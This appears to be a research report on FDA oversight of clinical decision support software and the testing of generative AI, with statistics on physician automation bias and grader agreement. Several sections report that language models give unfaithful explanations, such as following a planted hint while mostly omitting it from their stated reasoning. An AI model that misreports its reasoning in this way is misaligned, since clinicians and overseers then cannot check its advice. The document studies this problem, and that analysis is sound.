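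Version E is the hardest to classify because it may give a doctor a list of options or name a single best drug, depending on the question. The law applies the criteria to each software function according to its intended purpose, but a conversation can move between functions from one reply to the next. If a product combines exempt functions with device functions, the FDA cannot regulate the exempt ones as devices, although it can assess how they affect the others. This is workable when each function has its own screen, but it is hard to see how a reviewer would divide up a chat. The maker could restrict version E to summarizing records and retrieving guidelines, which the FDA accepts as decision support, but it would have to keep the conversation within those limits.

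A product with open-ended outputs can still qualify for the exemption. Deoras told the town hall that software based on a large language model may meet the review criterion if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. The outputs become steadily more open-ended from A to D, but under the 2022 guidance A, B and D were devices and C was exempt. How directive the outputs are explains this pattern much better than how open-ended they are.

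### Whether the FDA went beyond the law

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in 2025 that the agency had gone beyond what Congress intended. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), other critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the 2022 guidance held back innovative software by imposing unnecessary conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute.

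The statute's wording gives the critics a good deal of support. It does not mention lists, single answers or urgent decisions, and "give this patient amoxicillin" is a recommendation in ordinary English. The statute uses the plural, "recommendations", but under federal law a plural normally includes the singular.

Congress also provided other ways to deal with dangerous software. Under section 520(o)(3), the health secretary can bring a decision support function back under device law by finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must publish the evidence, allow at least 30 days for public comment, and consider the likelihood and severity of harm, how far the software is meant to support clinical judgment, and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its advice. A separate provision preserves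 the FDA's power over software that meets the test for Class III. Critics can reasonably ask why the agency needed to add conditions through guidance when it already had these powers.

The FDA can also point to the statute's text, which requires that the maker not intend a professional to rely primarily on *any* of the software's recommendations. A product that gives one answer and no alternatives may encourage such reliance, whatever its label says. The secretary's powers also can't fully replace conditions on entry. The secretary needs evidence that serious harm is likely, but makers of exempt software have no duty under device law to report the incidents that could provide it. By the time the evidence was strong enough, a faulty tool might have harmed many patients.

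The FDA's case seems strongest on urgent decisions, because a clinician needs time to review a recommendation independently. It is weaker on single answers, because a maker who wants to sell version B without FDA review could list two plausible drugs below the preferred one and meet the recommendation criterion while giving much the same advice. If one drug is clearly best, requiring a list could even make the software worse by showing the doctor inferior options. The 2026 policy removes much of the pressure to add such options, but when several drugs are suitable, a maker still has a reason to add token alternatives.

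The FDA's 2019 draft guidance had instead used the IMDRF's risk categories to help decide which decision support software to regulate, and had proposed enforcement discretion for some software that would remain a device. The FDA could then have regulated a tool for athlete's foot differently from one for sepsis, even if both named a single drug. The agency received 67 sets of comments, with some commenters wanting broader discretion and others narrower. The final 2022 guidance used neither the risk categories nor the proposed discretion, as the FDA's Sonja Fulmer told the webinar.

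Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA conceded in 2026. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, calls the changes "incremental" in its title. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) considers them more than minor and finds it unusual that the FDA did not seek public comment first. It also reports that Commissioner Makary presented the guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

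In practice, the critics got much of what they wanted for tools like version B. But the FDA did not accept their reading of the statute, and its guidance does not bind the agency, so a future commissioner could resume enforcing device requirements against single-answer software without Congress changing the law.

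## Whether clinicians can check the reasoning behind a generated answer

The Non-Device CDS exemption assumes that a clinician who sees the basis for a recommendation can review that basis and reject the recommendation if it is bad. This is plausible for a published dosing rule but less clearly plausible for text from a language model, partly because "the basis" could mean the *computation* that produced the recommendation, the *explanation* that comes with it, or the *outside evidence* it cites.

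### What there is to check

The drug apixaban prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Under its prescribing information, doctors should cut the dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg twice daily if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. A patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL meets all three and should get the lower dose.

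Software that applies this rule makes three comparisons and counts the results. If it displays those steps, the explanation the clinician sees is the computation itself. The clinician can compare it with the prescribing information and redo it on paper in a few seconds.

The patient comes from an invented case in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026), in which a hospital's language model recommends 5 mg. The model's explanation contains a false claim that the patient does not meet the criteria for a lower dose and a citation to guideline text that does not exist. A hurried physician approves the order, and the patient has a severe bleed.

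A language model writes its answer one token at a time, using billions of stored numbers to calculate a probability for each possible next token and then selecting one. No clinician could follow this calculation. The model can also write an explanation, but it produces that text the same way, so the explanation may not describe what led to the answer.

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, but need not mention every internal operation. In one of their examples, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorized table of sums. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method children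 learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the method was valid, but the explanation left out the table.

### The argument that generative models fail the review criterion

Xu argues that language models fail the FDA's review criterion in three ways. First, clinicians cannot inspect the model's computation, and any explanation the model writes afterwards is only another output. Second, its citations may be invented or may not support the claim, and a clinician can find out only by opening each one. Third, the screen typically shows one confident recommendation without the model's uncertainty, so a clinician cannot tell a near-certain recommendation from one that barely beat an alternative. Displaying the model's probabilities would not fully solve this, because they are probabilities of the next word, not of a drug being right for the patient.

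The strongest reply is that the statute concerns the basis for the recommendation, not how the software works. If a junior doctor recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban and points to the prescribing information, a senior colleague can check the advice without knowing what happened in the junior doctor's brain. Likewise, if a guideline matches the model's description of it and applies to the patient, the recommendation has a sound basis even if the model reached it by a shortcut.

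This reply is a persuasive reading of the statute, and it fits the FDA's statement that software based on a language model may meet the criterion. It is harder to reconcile with the FDA's own example of the mammogram follow-up tool. The agency treats that tool as a device partly because clinicians cannot tell which variables influenced its recommendation, which is a question about how the tool computed it.

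The reply also depends on the cited evidence supporting the advice and on clinicians noticing when it doesn't. Even then, checking a citation will not reveal a factor that influenced the model but is missing from its explanation. Suppose version B of the antibiotic tool names a drug because an old referral letter mentioned it, then cites a guideline that lists the drug among four acceptable options. The citation is accurate, but the clinician does not learn why the tool named that drug rather than one of the other three.

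### Whether written reasoning matches what drives the answer

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, with a quotation from the question for each step. The researchers then blanked out the quoted text for one step at a time and asked again. Removing the text changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

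In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with 150 questions on six models, five of them open-weight. When they removed a clinical concept that a model had cited as a key factor, the model's answer changed 23.3% of the time. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was incorrect (39.8%).

Even a perfectly faithful explanation could score badly on these tests. For example, a doctor who suspects meningitis because a patient has a fever, a stiff neck and an aversion to light would probably still suspect it if one of these symptoms were missing from the notes. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence. Similarly, the gap that Bolla and colleagues found might arise because models' answers are less stable on questions they get wrong, so almost any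 edit could change them.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing reasoning steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, which they consider likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But the two rates come from different sets of questions. ChatGPT got only about eight of the 100 questions wrong, so its correction rate depends on those few. Average accuracy also fell slightly for all three models when text was missing.

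Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and the models' accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two almost never did. Redundant symptoms cannot explain this result, because the hint changed the answers and most explanations left it out.

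When a model's explanation omits a hint, the omission matters to a clinician reviewing the advice, whatever caused it. A mistaken working diagnosis in a patient's notes might act much like a hint, although the experiment did not test this. A defender could say that developers train these models to take users at their word, and that omitting an obvious hint is hardly deception. Barez and colleagues mention other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The same models were barely affected when the experimenters tried to bias them through the position of the correct answer in worked examples, a method that had misled older models.

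All this evidence concerns multiple-choice questions and the models' outward behavior. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, found no clinical work that compares a model's internal processing with its written reasoning. It is therefore fair to conclude that an explanation can omit what decided the answer, but the evidence is not enough to estimate how often this happens in hospitals.

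### Whether citations support the claims

If a model's explanations don't reliably reflect its computation, the reply to Xu depends on the citations. Invented references are still common in some products but rare in others. *Trust, truth and transparency* examined the references that nine AI models gave for surgical information. Five models invented none, while Grok 3 invented 34% of its references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, which concerns surgery for a birth defect of the penis, two reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. They classified 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. They counted any article they could not retrieve as fabricated, which is a strict standard.

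A real reference may still fail to support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited about 4,600 real citations from three models working on unsolved biomedical research questions. One AI judge found that 15.9% of the cited papers did not support the claim, and another put the figure at 10.6%. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

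A doctor with only two minutes may also struggle to find the right evidence in a long guideline. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could show readers the evidence directly in *Verifiable by Construction*. They asked 14 models 222 synthetic questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked whether each quotation was in the guideline, and an AI judge then decided whether it supported every detail of the claim.

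Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. One of them, GPT-5.4, made about 2.4 claims per answer, with full support for 75.6% of its claims. If its failures were independent, about half of its answers would contain at least one claim without full support.

Most of these failures were partial. Of Claude Opus 5's claims, 97.7% were at least partly supported, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the fully supported share rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The guidelines could support most of the model's claims, but the model had not shown the reader enough to confirm them. The overall percentages do not distinguish a trivial missing detail from a missing dose.

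Using AI judges adds some uncertainty. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, warn that a judge that shares training data with the model it assesses may miss the same errors. Of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed, 13 used no human experts to check the judge. Zhang and colleagues did validate theirs against people.

The reply to Xu still holds in principle after these audits, since citations can give a clinician a basis to review. But the presence of a citation shows very little by itself, and products differ enough that a regulator could require evidence of how well a particular product provides that basis.

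### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Clinicians could compensate for bad citations and explanations by rejecting bad advice. Researchers have to look at cases where the AI is wrong to find out whether clinicians do this, because average accuracy can rise even when a tool leads some doctors to abandon correct answers.

An output can mislead an expert without being fluent, and one of the largest effects comes from a tool with a very narrow output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a single category on a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very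 experienced ones. These figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because the researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

Written advice can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

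The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points, though we cannot tell how many, may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The physicians also knew they could ignore the model and use other resources, which makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on training and voluntary use as safeguards.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. The "standard" advice gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, though it averaged 63 words. The other two kinds gave either five ranked diagnoses with short justifications or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

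| Form of advice | Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

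The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, the figures refer to the top diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognize errors, but the table gives only limited support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. They also received somewhat better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for the model's correctness, but it was not significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

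The result for lists casts some doubt on the reasoning in the FDA's 2022 guidance, which treated lists more leniently than single answers out of concern about automation bias. In this experiment, radiologists were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list than a wrong diagnosis on its own. The size of the gap is uncertain, because GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in different formats and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. The experiment also tested diagnosis from scans, which the exemption doesn't cover. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a list makes people think harder.

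Citations seem to have a mixed effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model that displayed its sources. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

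Before deciding whether to change an answer, each physician judged whether the sources supported the model's choice. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians who thought no source supported the model kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought at least one source did so kept theirs in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). The numbers are small, and the apparent support was not randomly assigned, so physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been readier to see support for the model's. But the pattern suggests that physicians can accept a relevant-looking source instead of checking the answer.

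In this study, the model's own answer was a single letter from a multiple-choice list, and the text the physicians saw came from guidelines and textbooks, not from a chatbot. The results therefore reflect the effect of displayed evidence more than that of open-ended output.

Other research suggests that explanations alone are unlikely to solve the problem. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians, whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI was biased. Adding image-based explanations did not significantly change how well they resisted the bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers sharply reduced the benefit that physicians got from AI, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, includes a study in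 which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics in which a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is some evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors to see whether physicians would catch them, so the trial does not contradict the experiments that did.

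### Open-endedness and opacity are separate properties

A system is opaque to the extent that its users cannot see or check why it gave a particular output. Chatbots are often both open-ended and opaque, but neither property requires the other:

| | Basis easy to check | Basis hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow output** | Apixaban dose from the three-condition rule | Insulin dose from a neural network, with no explanation |
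| **Open-ended output** | Treatment plan with a sufficient guideline quotation for each claim | Treatment plan with no sources, or with sources that do not support it |

The insulin example is realistic. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a neural network that recommends doses. Its developers tested how clinicians responded when they saw the dose alone and when they saw a deliberately faulty explanation. A dose is a single number that does not show how the network weighed the patient's meals, weight and past glucose readings. A plan with good quotations is far more open-ended and gives the clinician more to check.

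These trials do not show that clinicians handle paragraphs better than scores, because none of them compared a bare risk score with a well-sourced paragraph. Spitzer and colleagues came closest, and they found that reasoning improved overall accuracy without clearly improving resistance to wrong advice. There is also little direct evidence for the opposite worry, that clinicians trust fluent text more than they should. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The trial in Pakistan showed that wrong text misleads doctors, but it did not show that wrong text misleads them more than a wrong number would.

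The trials better support the more modest claim that clinicians can rely too much on outputs of any form, from a single category to a page of text. Ease of checking may matter more than form. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. If so, a regulator who sorted tools only by output form would overlook a risk by putting the opaque insulin calculator in the same low tier as the apixaban rule.

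Such a regulator could also discourage makers from explaining their products' advice. Version A of the antibiotic tool answers yes or no, without giving reasons. If its maker adds a paragraph of generated explanation, the tool has vastly more possible outputs, even though its recommendation still has only two values. A tier based on the whole output would then rise because the maker had tried to give clinicians something to check, and the maker could lower it by deleting the explanation. Basing the tier only on the recommendation would avoid this, but it would ignore any false statements in the explanation that might persuade a doctor to follow a wrong yes. A maker could reduce both problems by showing the patient data the tool used beside fixed passages from an approved guideline, where the guideline covers the case.

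## Why open-ended outputs are harder to test

Regulators have to judge a product before it has given most of its answers, so they rely on testing a sample, whereas a clinician only has to check the answer on the screen. Evaluators have well-established methods for testing devices with fixed outputs, but some parts of those methods work better than others as outputs become more open-ended.

### Testing a fixed output

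The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* covers devices with two possible outcomes, positive or negative. Version A of the antibiotic tool is such a device because it answers yes or no. To test it, an evaluator needs a sample of patients like those it is intended for and a benchmark that gives the right answer for each patient.

Suppose an evaluator runs version A on the records of 1,000 patients with suspected infections. A panel of specialists who can see later laboratory results decides that 400 of the patients needed an antibiotic. If version A answers yes for 380 of those 400, its *sensitivity* is 95%. If it answers no for 540 of the other 600, its *specificity* is 90%. These two figures account for every error, both the 20 patients who would have missed a drug they needed and the 60 who would have taken one unnecessarily. Another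 evaluator with the same records and the panel's answers should get the same result.

The precision of these figures depends on the sample size. In an example from the EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy*, MRI detected lung scarring with 89% sensitivity, measured against CT. Only 46 patients had the condition, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 77% to 96%.

### Target, scope and reproducibility

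Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of testing works because developers build a task-specific system to do one thing. That task defines success, so the evaluation has a clear target. Evaluators know what inputs the system will receive, so the evaluation's scope is bounded. Different evaluators can also reproduce the result by running the same inputs and computing the same score.

They argue that general-purpose AI lacks all three. A model trained to predict the next word has no medical task to be measured against, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that bear little resemblance to what people use the model for. Nobody can list those uses in advance. Developers also adapt the same model with different instructions and further training, which can change its behavior so much that evaluators can learn little about their own version from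 results on someone else's.

This argument is about models and applies only partly to finished products. Even if version A ran on a general-purpose model, an evaluator could still test it on 1,000 records, because a product built for one purpose again gives the evaluator a target and a scope. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, similarly suggest that benchmarks could be easier to develop for products with a narrow clinical use.

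Version D, which writes a treatment plan, has the same bounded scope as version A because it also receives only patients with suspected infections. But its target is less clear, since two good doctors could write different plans. Version E, the open conversation, has both a less clear target and a less bounded scope. Its users might ask about a drug interaction, whether the patient can fly next week, or how to explain the treatment to a worried parent.

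*Beyond Benchmarks* gives another reason to doubt that a system that passes one test will pass similar ones. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) compare AI benchmarks with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, because engineers understand the forces involved, but nobody has a comparable theory of language models. The researchers wrote 20 versions of each of 160 harmful requests, changing only the formatting and the wording around them. For most of the 11 models they tested, safety scores varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one model by as much as 20%. However, this problem comes from open-ended inputs, which a yes/no tool can also have.

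### What 300 clean cases can show

A calculation helps separate the effects of open-endedness from those of sample size. Suppose a product fails in a proportion *p* of cases and an evaluator tests *n* independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the evaluator sees none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

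If a product passes 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A product that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and gives 299 as the exact number of cases needed for a 1% bound. A single failure in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

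Small tests can look more reassuring than they are. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly identified all 28 of the most urgent cases, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such cases extended as low as 87.7%. Across all 112 cases, it got only 42.9% right.

The formula does not depend on the number of possible outputs. If the cases are representative and the graders recognize every failure, 300 test cases without a failure support the same claim about version D as about version A, even though D has far more possible outputs. Similarly, a pollster doesn't need a much larger sample for a country of 300 million people than for one of 3 million. A regulator would be mistaken to require more test cases only because a product has more possible outputs.

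Open-endedness makes the conditions behind the formula harder to meet. One condition is that the sample represents how people will use the product. Suppose one kind of question comes up in 1 in 1,000 of version E's conversations, and version E always answers it wrongly. A random sample of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of not including that question. The evaluator could then truthfully report a failure rate below 1%, even though every patient affected by that question got bad advice.

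To rule this out, an evaluator could test each kind of request separately, but the numbers grow quickly:

| Claim, if the test finds no failures | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate under 1% overall | 300 |
| The same, if graders catch 80% of bad answers | 375 |
| Under 1% for each of 50 kinds of request | 15,000 |
| The same, if graders catch 80% of bad answers | 18,750 |
| Under 1% for all 50 kinds at once, with 95% confidence in the whole set | about 34,500 |

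The figure in the last row is higher because 50 separate claims, each with a 5% chance of error, will probably include a few false ones. The evaluator can allow for this by holding each claim to a stricter standard, which takes about 690 cases per kind.

Narrow tools can need separate tests too. An evaluator might want to know how version A performs in children, pregnant women and people with kidney failure, and can draw up most of that list from the intended use. But version E's users decide what to ask it, and the evaluator can't set aside 300 cases for a kind of request that no one has foreseen.

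Another condition is that graders recognize failures. If they catch 80% of bad answers, a product that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.8% of the time, so the evaluator needs 375 clean cases (3/0.008). That increase is modest, but the calculation assumes that graders are equally likely to miss any kind of error. If they always overlook a certain drug interaction, for example, testing more cases will not reveal the error.

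Evaluators can also search for failures. Kaur imagines a search that would find a fault 90% of the time in an unsafe system and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, it would take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts to provide as much evidence. Skilled testers could therefore make up for some of the difficulty of sampling open-ended uses. But it is hard to know how often their search would find a fault that nobody has imagined, and a search designed to provoke failures does not measure how often they happen in practice.

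### Whether graders agree about free text

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 health care studies in which people graded a model's answers. The studies generally used five graders or fewer, and researchers often made up their own scoring criteria.

Larger panels show moderate agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' free-text answers to 200 questions were correct. Pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.61.

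*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who randomly guessed "met" 77% of the time would disagree in about 35% of cases.

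Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing the harshest graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Evaluators could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing fuller, clearer cases, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

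How much physicians disagree also depends on which model wrote the answers they are grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians that had each made 82,500 decisions about the same Chinese medical answers. Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across models, where 1 means perfect agreement. An evaluator could therefore be more certain about one product's failure rate than another's, even if both produce free text.

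Physicians also disagree about narrow outputs. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists agreed on 75.3% of breast biopsies and on only 48% of borderline ones. But once a panel settles the right diagnosis for a biopsy, that diagnosis can be used to test any number of products. With free text, graders have to judge each new answer, and do so again when the maker updates the model.

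Physician grading is expensive, so many researchers use AI graders. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with physicians on five clinical reasoning tasks, using 9,217 physician scores. On one set of difficult diagnostic cases, with a 19-point scoring scheme, physicians agreed with each other on 67% of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians on 68%, but GPT-5 agreed on only 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 28%. The three models' average scores for the same responses ranged from 57% to 74%, so a maker could change its product's apparent performance by 17 percentage points by choosing a different grader.

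Buckley and colleagues found that training a smaller model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On three of the five tasks, its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians.

AI graders also do better when each question is narrow. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an AI grader and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 specific scoring items, though all the answers came from one model. The review by Li and colleagues found the same pattern across studies, with agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, where agreement between physicians was often no higher. Evaluators can therefore make free text easier to grade by asking narrow questions about it, but they have to think of those questions first.

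If 95% of answers are acceptable, a grader that passes everything will agree with a perfect judge 95% of the time but catch no failures, so high agreement does not mean that a grader catches most bad answers. False alarms are also a problem. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of good answers will flag about six failures in 300 faultless cases, and someone will have to review them before the evaluator can use the 3/*n* rule.

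The scoring rule can matter more than the grader. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 at most the first 50 tokens of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are typically about 1,600 tokens long. GPT-5 solved 42% of the cases if the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12% if it had to come first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on output form in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six models the same 60 cases in several formats and checked whether each model recommended sufficiently urgent care. On the four clear emergencies, the models appeared to underestimate the urgency in 17% of responses to the original exam-style prompt, which required them to choose one of four letters. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages,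 the figure was 21% if the models had to reply with a letter and 50% if they could reply in free text.

The models may not have given worse advice in free text. Every free-text answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, but the scale offered only "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", and the AI graders chose the latter. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case, by contrast, three models gave the right advice every time in free text but chose the right multiple-choice letter in at most 24% of attempts. Fixed outputs are easier to score, but requiring them can change what the evaluator measures.

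### Benchmark scores and real users

Even perfect grading would not show what happens when people use a product. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any other source they liked. Each participant imagined being the patient in a medical scenario and had to name relevant conditions and decide what care to seek. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

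In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but better scores on the same benchmarks would not show that they do.

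Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues used the trial's data to estimate how much each cause contributed to the loss of accuracy (*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, 2026). Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when the models received patients' own descriptions instead of cases written by doctors, then to 64% when the information came out over a conversation. Better benchmarks could capture both effects. The remaining drop, from 64% to 34%, came from what people did with the advice, so evaluators could find it only by studying real users. The researchers warn that these proportions may not apply elsewhere.

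*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes the related criticism that benchmarks built on ready-made cases skip the stage when patients describe their problem in their own words. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper proposes clinical confirmation as well as benchmarking.

The trial is evidence that conversations with the public are hard to test. It does not show that open-ended output is the cause, because no group used a tool that asked fixed questions and gave a single recommendation. People might have left out symptoms or ignored the advice with that tool too.

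### Uncertainty and severity

These difficulties affect how much a regulator knows about a product's failure rate, which is separate from how much harm each failure does. Suppose version A is for patients who may have sepsis and passes 300 cases without a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Version E is only for conversations about athlete's foot and passes 30 without a failure, so its upper bound is about 10%. If 10,000 patients use each tool, there could be up to about 100 wrong decisions about sepsis and 1,000 bad conversations about athlete's foot. The regulator has more reason to worry about version A, even though it knows much less about version E's failure rate.

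Uncertainty is still a reason for scrutiny when the stakes are equal. If versions A and D are both for sepsis, and graders can't agree on which of D's plans are dangerous, a regulator could reasonably ask D's maker for more evidence. This supports the weaker form of the proposal, which compares only tools with the same use and stakes, to the extent that D is harder to test. With a well-defined use, reliable graders and thousands of representative cases, D's maker could know more about D's failure rate than a careless maker would know about A's.

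One objection is that open-ended outputs can also make the worst failure worse. For athlete's foot, version A can only recommend treatment wrongly or fail to recommend it, while version D could prescribe ten times the safe dose of a toxic drug. That difference is real, but it depends on which outputs are possible, not how many there are. A tool that chooses among 40 harmless creams has more possible outputs than one that chooses between a cream and a tablet that can damage the liver, but its worst mistake is less serious.

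Current automated grading is not much help in judging how serious errors are. None of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether AI graders weighted errors suitably by severity. A product that made ten trivial mistakes could therefore score worse than a product that made a single fatal mistake.

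## How the FDA proposes to assess generative AI devices

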